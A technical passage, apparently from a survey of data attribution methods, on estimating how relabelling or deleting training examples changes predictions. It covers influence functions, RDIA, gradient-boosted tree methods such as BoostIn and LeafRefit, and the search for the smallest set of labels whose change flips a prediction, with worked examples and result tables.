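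Relabelling and deletion can also rank examples differently. Suppose that changing one example's label by a full unit would shift the loss at a test case by 0.01, and that the example's residual is 0.5. For a second example, the shift would be 0.03 and the residual is 0.02. Removing the first example changes the loss by about 0.005 and removing the second by about 0.0006, so the first has about eight times the effect when removed. But relabelling the second has three times the effect of relabelling the first. The two rankings have different specifications, in the sense of Li and colleagues, so finding out which edits matter requires scoring edits rather than removals. The larger effect of relabelling also fits the finding of Yang and colleagues that flipping a prediction takes fewer relabelled examples than removed ones.

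### Choosing the new label

If the new label is a verified correction, the edit measures how much an actual mistake affected the prediction. Verifying the correction requires evidence from outside the model, such as a review of the post by someone who knows the labelling rules.

Flipping a label to the opposite class requires no such evidence. If the old label was right, the flip introduces a mistake, and its effect shows how far a single wrong label could push the prediction. An auditor worried about careless or malicious annotators may want to know this, but it isn't evidence that the original data contained errors.

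With more than two classes, a label has no single opposite. One can draw the new class at random and average over many draws, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to labelling errors in general. For the post in the table, the average push would be +0.5 towards hate speech, +0.5 towards offensive and −1 for normal. One can also change all the selected labels to the same chosen class. Brophy and colleagues did this with up to 2% of the training labels, which tests how strongly the most influential examples can shift a prediction in one direction.

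In regression the new label can be any number, so the effect of an edit depends on how much the label shifts. To compare examples fairly, one can shift each label by the same amount or by as much as that label could plausibly be wrong.

Changing a point's label to the value that the other points alone predict has exactly the same effect as removing the point. In the earlier data with the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 5), the first two points predict 2 at $x = 2$. Relabelling the third point as 2 lowers the prediction at $x = 3$ from 5 to 3, and so does removing it.

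### Relabelling harmful examples instead of discarding them

Kong and colleagues developed RDIA to improve models, not to explain single predictions. Earlier methods used influence functions to find harmful training examples and discard them, whereas RDIA relabels them. It first trains a model and estimates how removing each training example would change the loss on a small set of clean examples. It then relabels each example whose removal would lower that loss by more than a chosen threshold, and retrains the model.

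With two classes, the new label is the opposite one. With more, RDIA makes no attempt to find the true class. It gives the old class $m$ a weight of zero and each of the other $K - 1$ classes the weight

$$y^*_k = \frac{\ln(1 - p_m)}{(K - 1)\ln p_k}.$$

The post from the table would get weights of 0.29 for hate speech and 0.46 for offensive, which need not add up to 1. These weights change the loss on the example from $-\ln p_m$ to $-\ln(1 - p_m)$, which is low whenever the model gives a high probability to any class other than the old one.

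Kong and colleagues prove that relabelling harmful examples in this way gives a lower test loss than discarding them. Their proof uses the ratio between the effects of relabelling and removing an example. If removing an example lowers the loss, relabelling it moves the parameters further in the same direction, so the estimated loss falls more. The proof assumes that each change is infinitesimal, that the examples affect the loss independently, and that the clean examples come from the same distribution as the test cases.

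Real edits are not infinitesimal, so a larger change in the right direction can overshoot. Take the logistic version of the crude model, with labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and a predicted probability of 0.6 for every post, and suppose that half of the test posts are hate. The test loss is 0.714 and would be lowest at a probability of 0.5. Removing one hate post lowers the probability to 0.5 and the loss to 0.693. Relabelling it instead lowers the probability to 0.4, which brings the loss back to 0.714. The effects of the edits are also not independent. All three hate posts count as harmful because they have the same gradient, but relabelling all three would push the predicted probability of hate towards 0, and the test loss would grow without limit. The risk of overshooting is greatest for examples that the model fits closely, which are also the examples where, according to the theorem, relabelling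 has the largest advantage over removal.

Also, with three or more classes, the theorem covers a model trained on the changed loss, and a model trained on the new labels may behave differently. The proof uses the gradient of $-\ln(1 - p_m)$, but the new labels, held fixed, match only that loss's value at the current parameters, not its gradient.

In experiments, relabelling nevertheless did well. Kong and colleagues used ten public datasets, including medical records, news posts, advertising clicks and images. They tried logistic regression on all ten and neural networks on two. Some of the test losses were:

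| Data and model | Plain training | Harmful examples removed | Harmful examples relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.0914 | 0.0731 | 0.0649 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.5170 | 0.5083 | 0.4920 |
| Adult (incomes), logistic regression | 0.3383 | 0.3383 | 0.3383 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7, logistic regression | 0.0245 | 0.0221 | 0.0207 |
| CIFAR-10, network with eight layers | 0.7744 | 0.7859 | 0.6052 |
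| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 1.1641 | 1.1721 | 1.2631 |

With logistic regression, relabelling examples worked better than deleting them on nine of ten datasets and equally well on the tenth, though some of the gains over training on the original data were tiny. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, relabelling did worse than leaving the data alone. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the network's poor fit, which made it hard to tell which examples were harmful.

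These datasets contained no deliberate errors, so many of the labels that RDIA changed were presumably correct. A lower test loss therefore does not prove that the new labels are correct. Relabelling too many examples can also raise the loss. On the MNIST task, relabelling 71 of the 11,684 training images produced the loss of 0.0207 in the table, but relabelling 530 raised it to 0.0903, nearly four times the loss from plain training.

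When Kong and colleagues flipped 80% of the MNIST labels, RDIA lowered the loss from 1.60 to 0.04. This is less surprising given that, with two classes, flipping 80% of the labels leaves as much information as flipping 20%. Most labels are simply reversed, and the clean examples reveal this. RDIA needs enough clean examples, though. With 40% of the labels wrong, the test loss was 0.34 with 100 clean images and 0.08 with 1,000. The loss on the 100 clean images themselves was only 0.07, so RDIA had tailored the labels to those particular images.

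Kumar and Hemachandra's newer method for graph networks gives each suspect node a single class, the most probable one other than its old label. Their theorem has the same form as RDIA's, but it covers a label with reduced weight, while their experiments use full weight. They tested the method on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, with 50 clean nodes to guide it. With 10% of the labels corrupted, it restored the true class for 79.1% of the wrong labels it had correctly identified. With 50% corrupted, this fell to 58.4%, but the cleaned data still raised accuracy from 59.1% to 80.5% at that level of random noise. The gain was much smaller, from 43.7% to 51.8%, when the errors in each class all went to one other class.

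The new labels get worse as noise increases partly because they come from a model that learned from the wrong ones. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) argues that evidence against an old label is not evidence for the model's replacement. It measured how strongly wrong labels redirected training at different depths of an image network trained on CIFAR-10. As the share of wrong labels rose from 20% to 80%, the measure rose from 1.57 to 2.05 in an early block of layers and from 1.83 to 3.83 in a late one. The model's replacement label depends on the late layers, which wrong labels disturb most.

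### Finding the labels that need correcting

People can supply better labels than the model, but they can't check everything. One way to decide what they should check first is self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. In logistic regression, the estimate is

$$\hat I(z, z) = \frac{1}{n}(p - y)^2\, x^\top H^{-1} x.$$

Self-influence has the squared residual as a factor, whereas the effect of a label edit does not depend on the residual. This helps in a search for mistakes, because a label far from the model's prediction is more likely to be wrong. The other factor in self-influence is large for unusual inputs. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore prefer self-influence to the size of the loss, which does not reflect how an example relates to the rest of the data.

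This dependence on the residual also makes systematic labelling errors harder to find. If annotators consistently mislabel one kind of post, the model learns their rule and the residuals become small. The review *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (2023) warns that influence on the loss can miss such errors. It describes an alternative that starts from a user's complaint about a particular result and looks for training examples whose repair would resolve it.

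Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, present CINCER, a method that shows annotators why a label is suspicious. Labelled examples arrive one at a time, and CINCER flags an example if the model gives some other class a probability at least 0.2 higher than the one it gives the label. It then looks for a counter-example among the training examples labelled with the class the model predicts for the new example. It picks the one whose removal would most increase the probability of the suspicious label. The annotator sees the pair and can relabel either example or both. If the counter-example is mislabelled, the new example's label may have been right.

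Teso and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in five datasets. CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more examples than the alternatives, one of which had the annotator check only the new examples. It found about three quarters of the wrong labels, compared with half for the other methods, and about 95% of its questions involved a wrong label. Relabelling the counter-example consistently led to better predictions than a variant that discarded it whenever the annotator confirmed the new label. But CINCER scores examples by the effect of removing them, so it can overlook a wrong label that the model fits closely, even where correcting that label would have a large effect.

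Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, looked for label errors concentrated in one class, as might happen if annotators were less careful with one group of patients. They first took the 4s and 9s from MNIST, 11,791 training images in all, and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. After training a small network on these data, they averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network got wrong. At one threshold, this score flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others, or roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones. However, they knew which labels they had flipped when they examined the thresholds, whereas someone with ordinary data would have to choose a threshold without that knowledge.

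Wrong labels were much harder to find among chest X-rays. In the CheXpert dataset, Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, to negative. The flipped labels again tended to have more harmful scores, but so did many correct ones. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. This is weak evidence, because if half of the images were originally positive, one label in ten would be wrong, and a random list of ten images would include three or more flipped labels about 7% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the images well enough, and that computing the curvature for only its last layer may have made the scores less reliable. They did not correct any labels and retrain, so their study does not show how much correcting the errors would help.

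Two other studies from 2026 used self-influence to find doubtful labels and then acted on the results. *DiffInf* (2026) picks out face images whose labels don't seem to fit, then has an image generator alter the picture instead of the label. Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, worked with models that score generated videos on five criteria, such as visual quality and how well the video matches the text prompt. They computed self-influence separately for each and found that a video with a suspicious score on one criterion often had unremarkable scores on the others. This is an argument for editing, since one can correct the doubtful score and keep the other four, while removing the video loses all five.

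Wang and colleagues compared removing the high-risk videos with keeping every video but giving its doubtful scores less weight. The model's correlation with human ratings of text match rose from 0.506 to 0.516 with removal and to 0.525 with the lower weights. The average correlation across all five qualities was about the same for both methods, at 0.696 with removal and 0.694 with the lower weights, compared with 0.683 with neither.

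## Label edits in gradient-boosted trees

Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, call gradient-boosted trees the dominant method for tabular data. The influence function assumes that a small change in the data moves a model's parameters by a small amount, which is only partly true of trees. The values in a tree's leaves can shift gradually, but its splits change abruptly. A tree might switch from splitting the posts by whether they contain a certain word to splitting them by something else, and that switch has no derivative. Brophy and colleagues therefore had to decide how to treat the splits before they could estimate the effect of an edit.

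### How a leaf gets its value

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees, one after another. It starts by giving every case the same score. For each training example it then computes the first derivative of the loss with respect to the score, $g_i$, and the second derivative, $h_i$. A new tree divides the examples into leaves, choosing at each step the split that promises the largest fall in the loss. Each leaf $l$ gets the value

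$$\theta_l = -\frac{\sum_{i \in l} g_i}{\sum_{i \in l} h_i + \lambda},$$

where the regularisation constant $\lambda$ keeps the values of small leaves close to zero. The model adds a fraction $\eta$ of this value, the learning rate, to the score of every example in the leaf. It then recomputes the derivatives and builds the next tree.

With the logistic loss, $g_i = p_i - y_i$ and $h_i = p_i(1 - p_i)$. If a leaf holds five posts with labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and each starts with a score of zero, every probability is 0.5. The first derivatives add up to −0.5 and the second derivatives to 1.25, so with $\lambda = 0$ the leaf's value is 0.4. If one label changes from 1 to 0, the first derivatives add up to +0.5 and the value becomes −0.4. The second derivatives don't contain the label, so their sum, which is the denominator of the leaf's value, stays the same.

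### Retraining, or refitting only the leaves

Leave-one-out retraining rebuilds every tree, including its splits, for each edit. Sharchilev and colleagues (2018) introduced a faster version, LeafRefit, in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*. It assumes that the structure of the model stays fixed, so it keeps the splits and recomputes only the leaf values. In a doctoral dissertation, Brophy (2022) adapts LeafRefit to label edits by refitting the leaves with the relabelled example in place of the original.

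A tree with a single split shows what the assumption can miss. Suppose the training data has nine posts. Three contain both words A and B and have label 1, three contain neither and have label 0, and three contain only A and have labels 1, 1 and 0. The value of a leaf is the average of its labels. The total squared error is 0.83 after splitting on A and 1.33 after splitting on B, so the tree splits on A. A new post that contains only A lands in a leaf with five 1s and one 0, so its prediction is 0.83.

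If one of the two 1s among the A-only posts is changed to 0 and the split is held fixed, the prediction for the new post falls to 0.67. But the edit also now makes B the better split, since splitting on B leaves an error of 0.83 and splitting on A leaves 1.33. A retrained tree splits on B, groups the new post with the six posts that lack B, and predicts 0.17. The true effect of the edit is −0.67, four times what the fixed-structure assumption gives. In a boosted model, later trees could make up for some of this difference.

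### Derivatives of the leaf values

Three faster methods estimate how the leaf values would change instead of refitting them. LeafInfluence, also from Sharchilev and colleagues, adapts the influence function to trees. LeafInfSP is a rougher version of LeafInfluence, and BoostIn, from Brophy and colleagues, adapts TracIn. For all three, Brophy and colleagues estimate the effect of a label edit as the combined effect of removing the example with its old label and adding it with the new one.

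BoostIn considers only the trees in which the training example and the test case share a leaf. For each such tree $m$, it multiplies the change in the leaf's value by the derivative of the loss at the test case:

$$\hat I(z_i, z_t) = \sum_{m:\ \text{shared leaf}} \eta\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_m(x_t)} \cdot \frac{g_i + h_i\theta_l}{\sum_{j \in l} h_j + \lambda},$$

where $f_m(x_t)$ is the score of the test case after $m$ trees.

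What this becomes for a label edit is a derivation from the formula, not a finding that Brophy reports. With the logistic loss, the old and new versions of the example have the same $h_i$, and their first derivatives differ by exactly $y^* - y$. Everything else in the last numerator cancels:

$$\text{change in loss} \approx \sum_{m:\ \text{shared leaf}} \eta\,\big(p_m(x_t) - y_t\big)\,\frac{y^* - y}{\sum_{j \in l} h_j + \lambda}.$$

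As in logistic regression, the training example's own residual drops out of BoostIn's estimate of a label edit's effect. The test case falls in one leaf of each tree, so every training example in that leaf with the same label gets the same contribution from that tree. For a given test case, ranking edits with BoostIn therefore amounts to counting the leaves each training example shares with it, with some trees weighted more than others.

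The weight is largest when the second derivatives in the leaf have a small sum, either because the leaf holds few examples or because the model already predicts probabilities near 0 or 1 for them. The sum is 2.5 for ten posts at a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.2 for ten posts at 0.98. With $\lambda = 1$, an edit moves the value of the first leaf by 0.29 and that of the second by 0.84.

If the scores from earlier trees stay the same, the estimated change in the leaf's value from a label edit is exact. In the leaf with five posts, the estimate is $(0 - 1)/1.25 = -0.8$, which matches the drop from 0.4 to −0.4. The estimate for removing the same post is −0.32, while the true change is −0.4.

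### Effects that pass from tree to tree

However, the scores from earlier trees also change. Once an edit changes one leaf, every example in that leaf gets a new score and new derivatives, which then change the leaves those examples fall into in later trees. Brophy calls this the cascade effect.

Squared error makes the cascade easy to follow. In a small case, the training set has four examples, A, B, C and D, and the model starts from their average label and adds the output of each tree in full ($\eta = 1$, $\lambda = 0$). The first tree groups A with B and C with D, and the second groups A with C and B with D. The edit raises the label of B by 1.

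| Example | Leaf shared with B | Change after the first tree | Change after both trees | Sum over shared leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First tree | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| B | Both trees | +0.5 | +0.75 | +1 |
| C | Neither tree | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| D | Second tree | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

The last column shows what BoostIn's leaf formula gives for the predictions. It is too high for A, B and D, and it misses the change in C's prediction. C never shares a leaf with B, but it shares one with A in the second tree. The first tree raises A's prediction even though A's label hasn't changed, and the second tree corrects for this by lowering the value of the leaf that holds A and C.

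The error can grow large over many trees. If a hundred trees with a learning rate of 0.1 all kept the five posts from the earlier leaf together, BoostIn's sum would estimate that one edit lowers the log-odds by about 8.3, while retraining would lower them by only 0.81. TracIn had the same problem with the fitted line.

LeafInfluence accounts for how a change in one tree affects later trees, but it is slow. Scoring all $n$ training examples in a model with $T$ trees takes on the order of $Tn^3$ operations, compared with $Tn$ for BoostIn. Brophy found that BoostIn was more than ten thousand times faster and that LeafInfluence took longer than retraining the model.

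Models trained with squared error don't require this choice between speed and completeness. Geertsema and Lu prove that, with the tree structures fixed, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and that the weights depend only on the leaves and the learning rate. Changing a label therefore changes the prediction by exactly the label change times its weight, including the effect of the cascade, much as in least squares. The third and fourth columns of the table show such weights. Computing all the weights for one prediction takes a single backward pass through the trees, on the order of $Tn$ operations. With 100 trees and ten million training examples, computing the weights for ten predictions took 121 seconds. Refitting the leaves with LeafRefit should in principle give the same answer, but with far more computation.

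The result does not extend to boosted classifiers trained with the logistic loss. These models start from the log-odds of the share of positive labels, which is not a weighted sum of the labels, and fit each later tree using probabilities computed with the sigmoid function, which is nonlinear. The result does hold for random forests and single classification trees, whose probabilities are averages of labels.

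Geertsema and Lu also compared other methods with these exact weights. In each of 20 regression datasets, they raised 30 training labels by one standard deviation, one at a time. TREX, a method based on similarity, had an average correlation of about 0.67 with the true changes in prediction, and BoostIn about 0.28. The comparison apparently used BoostIn's ordinary removal scores, which contain the training example's residual and measure the effect on a loss instead of on the prediction. A version adapted to label edits might have done considerably better.

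### Similarity instead of sensitivity

TREX and TreeSim also keep the trees fixed, but they measure how similar two examples are by the leaves they share, giving more weight to leaves that hold few training examples. TreeSim uses this similarity as the size of a training example's score, which is positive if the example's label matches that of the test case and negative if it doesn't. TREX trains a second, simpler model on the leaf memberships to imitate the boosted trees. This model's prediction is a sum with one term for each training example, and TREX estimates an example's influence by removing its term and recomputing the loss.

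Brophy describes how to adapt leave-one-out retraining, LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, LeafInfSP and BoostIn to label edits, but not TREX or TreeSim. The study's code library, *TreeInfluence*, has a separate file for each of those five methods whose name ends in "LE", presumably for "label edit", but only one version each of TREX and TreeSim. The edit experiment therefore probably used the same scores for TREX and TreeSim as for removals.

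For TreeSim, it makes little difference whether training examples are ranked by their original scores or by the scores of their edits. Suppose the model correctly gives a test case label 1, and we want to choose which training labels to change to 0. A training example with label 1 and similarity $k$ has a score of $k$. With label 0 it would have a score of $-k$, so the edit scores $2k$. An example that already has label 0 would not change, so its edit scores zero. The examples with label 1 therefore come first in both rankings, in the same order. TreeSim's scores also contain no residual, which is appropriate for an edit. TREX's scores do contain one, because the size of each term depends on how badly the second model fits that example, so TREX's suitability for edits is harder to explain.

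### The edit experiment

Brophy and colleagues tested the methods on 22 tabular datasets, of which 13 had two classes, one had more than two, and eight had numerical labels. They trained boosted trees with four widely used programs, LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were too slow for the larger datasets, so the main comparison covers 13 smaller ones, though Brophy and colleagues report the same trends on all 22.

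For each of 100 randomly chosen test cases, each method ranked the training examples from most to least helpful. The researchers changed the labels of the top-ranked 0.1% of the training data, then 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, retraining the model each time. A method did well if the loss on the test case rose a lot.

All the selected labels were changed to the same value. With two classes, this was the opposite of the class the model predicted for the test case. With more classes, it was another class drawn at random. With numerical labels, it was half the average label if the prediction was above the average, and one and a half times the average otherwise. This design suits test cases the model gets right. If a two-class model is wrong about a test case, the opposite of its prediction is the true class, so the edits should tend to lower the loss at the true label.

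LeafRefit ranked first. LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim also ranked highly, ahead of BoostIn, which did clearly better than LeafInfSP. BoostIn matched or nearly matched the best method in most of the other tests, two of which also involved labels.

| Test | What happened to the selected examples | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|
| One test case | Removal of up to 2% | LeafRefit by rank, BoostIn slightly ahead by size of effect |
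| One test case | Label edits to one chosen value, up to 2% | LeafRefit, then LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim |
| Many test cases | Removal of up to 50% | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |
| Many test cases | Random new labels for up to 50% | BoostIn |
| Many test cases | Correction of deliberately flipped labels | BoostIn and LeafInfSP, slightly ahead of ranking by loss |

BoostIn ranked low in the edit test, but it raised the loss by about as much as LeafInfluence and TreeSim did. This fits the derivation above, in which BoostIn's edit score is a kind of leaf similarity. LeafRefit also accounts for the cascade, which may be why it came first, although the experiment was not designed to isolate the cascade's effect.

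Choosing the right labels to edit made a great difference. Brophy's chart shows the rise in loss as a multiple of the rise produced by randomly selected examples. The scale for label edits has marks at 20 and 40 times, while the scale for removals at a single test case has marks only up to 3 times. The effect of a random edit is therefore a very poor guide to the effect of a well-chosen one, as the importance of shared leaves would suggest. Each scale has its own baseline, so the chart does not show that edits raised the loss ten times as much as removals.

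The experiment judged the methods by how they ranked the training examples. It didn't test whether they predicted the right amount of change, so someone who wants to know whether correcting a batch of labels would reverse a decision still has to retrain the model.

Geertsema and Lu also tested the rankings by removal. For up to 100 test cases per dataset, they removed the training examples with the largest weights, again up to 2% of the data, and retrained. Removing examples by their weights moved the prediction furthest on 14 of the 20 datasets and was statistically level with the best method on 18. On the Titanic data, the average movement was 14.0, compared with 9.8 for TREX, 7.2 for BoostIn and 1.3 for random choices. The weights did well even though they measure sensitivity to labels and ignore the residuals, which the effect of a removal depends on. One possible reason is that the test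 removed examples in groups. If several neighbours of the test case all have the label 5 and the model fits them perfectly, removing any one of them has no effect on the prediction, but removing all of them forces the model to predict from more distant examples.

### Why leave-one-out retraining chose poor sets

Leave-one-out retraining did badly throughout, even though it makes no assumption about the splits. In the single-case removal test, it was only slightly better than choosing at random. Its scores also correlated little with those of any other method.

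To find out why, Brophy removed examples one at a time instead of in batches. Removing the first example chosen by leave-one-out retraining raised the loss more than removing any other method's first choice, as expected, since leave-one-out retraining had measured exactly that effect. With further removals, the loss fell back and then levelled off, while the removals chosen by BoostIn and LeafRefit kept raising it. The same spike appeared across datasets and programs.

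The cause is that removing one example can change which of two close splits a tree chooses, and every later tree then builds on the result. On the Adult income dataset, Brophy counted how many trees put each training example in the same leaf as a test case, before and after removing the example that leave-one-out retraining ranked first. The counts changed noticeably.

Such effects do not add up, as the example of the nine posts shows. Two of the A-only posts have label 1. Changing either label alone lowers the prediction for the new post by 0.67, so the two edits' leave-one-out retraining scores are both high and sum to 1.33. Changing both labels lowers the prediction by only 0.83, because both scores include the full effect of the tree switching from word A to word B, which can happen only once. In a larger dataset, the top-ranked examples may mostly be ones that would each change the same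 close choice between splits, so after the first edit, the others would have little further effect.

LeafRefit and BoostIn don't account for the switch to new splits, so they underestimate the effect of the first edit. But they measure how much each label affects the leaves its example shares with the test case, and at least part of that effect remains after other examples change. This makes them worse at estimating the effect of a single edit but better at choosing a set of edits, even though the reference models were retrained and could choose new splits.

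One remedy is to rescore the remaining examples on the retrained model after each deletion. Brophy tried this, and it improved every method except random choice, with leave-one-out retraining improving markedly. Leave-one-out retraining still levelled off after a while, and BoostIn and LeafRefit overtook it. Picking the example with the largest immediate effect at every step can use up the close choices early without weakening the broader support for the prediction.

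These one-at-a-time tests involved only deletions. The same probably holds for label edits, because the choice of splits depends on the first derivatives, and changing an example's label usually alters its first derivative by more than deleting the example does. Leave-one-out retraining did poorly in the edit experiment too. When choosing a set of edits, it is therefore better to rescore the candidates after each edit, and the number of models this requires depends on the method. With 820 training examples, about as many as in the Concrete dataset that Brophy used, changing 2% of the labels means 16 edits. To choose them for a single test case, leave-one-out retraining would need about 13,000 models, while BoostIn would need 16, one after each edit.

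## Finding the fewest labels whose change flips a prediction

The experiments on boosted trees fixed the number of label edits in advance and measured how much the loss changed. Someone challenging a decision would instead want to know how few labels would have had to be different to reverse it. The smallest flipping set is the smallest group of training examples whose relabelling changes the predicted class of a test case.

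Trying every set of labels is not a feasible way to find the smallest set whose change flips a prediction. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, calculate that there are about $2.74 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose 10 labels among 10,000. With two classes, each choice gives one changed dataset and one model to train. At a billion models a second, training them all would take about 87 quadrillion years. A practical search has to score the labels one at a time and then combine the scores, which works well only if the effect of changing several labels together is about the sum of their separate effects.

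### An exact answer for linear regression

In least squares, the effects of label edits add up, because the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights depend only on the inputs. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use this to solve the search exactly. If $z_i$ is the weight on example $i$, changing its label by $\delta_i$ changes the prediction by $z_i\delta_i$, whatever happens to the other labels. To lower a prediction as far as possible with $k$ edits, they compute the largest fall that each label's permitted change can cause, sort the labels by that number and edit the top $k$. No other $k$ edits can lower the prediction further, because the total fall is the sum of the individual falls. Raising $k$ one step at a time until the prediction crosses the threshold gives the smallest flipping set, and the labels need to be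 sorted only once.

For problems with two classes, Meyer and colleagues code the labels as −1 and +1, fit an ordinary regression and predict the class from the sign of the result. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to four examples whose squared inputs add up to 25, then predict the class of a test case at $x = 5$. The label of training example $i$ has weight $5x_i/25$ in the result.

| Training input | Label | Weight | Contribution to the prediction | Change if the label is flipped |
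|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The prediction is 1.4, so the test case belongs to the positive class. Flipping the label at $x = 4$ lowers the prediction to −0.2, so the smallest set of labels that flips the class has one member. If that label is certain and can't be edited, flipping one of the two labels at $x = 2$ lowers the prediction only to 0.6, while flipping both lowers it to −0.2.

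The user can impose such restrictions by setting the number of labels that may be wrong, the range within which each label may move, and which examples may be edited. In practice, Meyer and colleagues also add a penalty that keeps the parameters small, which replaces $X^\top X$ with $X^\top X + \lambda I$. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$.) The penalty changes the weights, but they still don't depend on the labels, so the answer remains exact.

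They used real data to calculate the share of test cases whose predicted class would stay the same under every permitted set of edits. The three tasks were to predict whether a lender approved a mortgage, whether a person in Wisconsin earned more than $50,000, and whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7.

| Share of training labels that may change | Mortgages | Incomes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
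| 0.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.5% | 79.4% | 67.8% | 93.1% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| 4% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 23.3% |

If 1% of the labels are wrong, about half of the income predictions could flip. This is a worst case, because the search picks, separately for each prediction, the 1% of labels most likely to flip it. The same number of errors scattered at random would push a prediction in both directions and partly cancel out. The figures therefore show which predictions are certain to withstand a given number of errors, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary errors would flip one. A stronger penalty on the parameters made more predictions safe but reduced accuracy somewhat.

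The calculation took 37 seconds for 1,000 people in the income data. At the time, Meyer and colleagues considered exact answers impractical even for models as simple as decision trees.

### How the choice of editable labels changes who is affected

In the table, any label can change in either direction. If an auditor suspects a particular bias, only some changes are plausible, and which ones can depend on how the auditor describes the bias. Suppose women at a company earn less than men for the same work. The auditor can treat the women as underpaid by up to $10,000 each and allow their salaries in the training data to rise, or treat the men as overpaid and allow theirs to fall.

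Meyer and colleagues tested both approaches on the income and mortgage data. In one version, labels could change only for members of the disadvantaged group, and only from unfavourable to favourable. In the other, they could change only for members of the advantaged group, and only from favourable to unfavourable. With 12% of all income labels open to change, no prediction was safe when there was no restriction on whose labels could change or in which direction. More than 95% were safe when only Black people's labels could change to favourable, largely because fewer than 2% of the people in the data were Black. Just over 60% were safe when only White people's labels could change to unfavourable.

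The restrictions did not protect everyone equally. In the income data from five states, allowing only Black people's labels to rise made many more predictions safe for White people, but only somewhat more for Black people. Under the other restrictions, too, the group whose labels stayed fixed gained more, probably because a person's prediction depends most on the labels of similar people. Even without restrictions, a larger share of predictions were safe for men than for women in every state except Wisconsin, and the gap was sometimes more than 20 percentage points.

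Whoever decides which labels are open to doubt partly decides whose predictions will appear doubtful. Meyer and colleagues argue that no choice is neutral and that people who know the subject as well as the data should help make it. Their own rules for race and gender, which they call toy examples, use only two categories for each.

### Estimating the set in logistic regression

In logistic regression, the effect of one edit depends on the others, so the weights have to be estimated. Yang and colleagues adapted an algorithm that Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, had used to find the fewest examples to delete. For each training example, the adapted algorithm estimates how much flipping its label would change the predicted probability $p_t$ of the test case:

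$$\Delta_i p_t \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla p_t^\top H^{-1}\left(\nabla L(x_i, y_i^*) - \nabla L(x_i, y_i)\right).$$

The minus sign is the one missing from the printed paper.

The algorithm then sorts the examples by these estimates and adds the estimates to the predicted probability, strongest first, until the result crosses the classification threshold. If the probability is 0.60, the threshold is 0.50 and the three strongest estimates are −0.05, −0.04 and −0.03, the estimated probability falls to 0.55, then 0.51, then 0.48, and the algorithm returns those three labels. If the result never crosses the threshold, the algorithm returns nothing. One search took between 19 and 299 milliseconds on a laptop processor, depending on the data.

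The returned set is only a candidate until someone changes the labels and retrains the model. According to the paper's abstract, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples "can always flip a prediction", but the heading over the corresponding results uses "usually", and the paper's results table does not support "always". The table below compares those results with Yang, Jain and Wallace's results for deleting training examples. The features are either word counts or numerical summaries of the text from BERT, a language model released in 2018. The percentages are shares of all test cases.

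| Data and features | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: flip confirmed by retraining | Deletion: flip confirmed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 61% | 49% | not tested |
| Movie reviews, word counts | 100% | 72% | 78% |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 100% | 73% | 72% |
| Essay grades, word counts | 77% | 40% | 11% |
| Essay grades, BERT | 76% | 39% | 8% |
| Hate speech, word counts | 99% | 87% | 60% |
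| Hate speech, BERT | 99% | 86% | 44% |
| Tweets, word counts | 100% | 75% | 91% |
| Tweets, BERT | 100% | 68% | 68% |

Retraining confirmed a flip in 39% to 87% of test cases. On the essays, about half of the proposed sets did not flip the prediction. On word counts from tweets, the older deletion method flipped more predictions than relabelling did, even though relabelling is usually a stronger change than deletion.

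With a threshold of 0.5, some flipping set exists for every test case, because flipping every training label in a logistic regression changes every probability $p$ to $1 - p$. When the algorithm found no set, as for 39% of the loan cases, it had therefore underestimated how much flipping labels would change the probability, possibly because it extrapolates from the slope of the probability at its present value. At a probability of 0.98, a small change in the log-odds moves the probability by only about a thirteenth as much as it does at 0.5, and the estimate does not allow for the slope getting steeper as the probability falls toward 0.5.

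When the algorithm found a set, it was small. *Relabel Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang and Yu, 2023) is an earlier version of this work. In the later version, Yang and colleagues compare the average number of labels to edit with the average number of examples to delete, for training data with no deliberate errors. The deletion figures come from the better of two methods, which repeats the search within the set it has already found.

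| Data | Training examples | Labels to edit | Share of the training data | Examples to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67.0 | 0.3% | 440.4 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 138.5 | 2.0% | 636.8 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49.3 | 0.5% | 411.6 |

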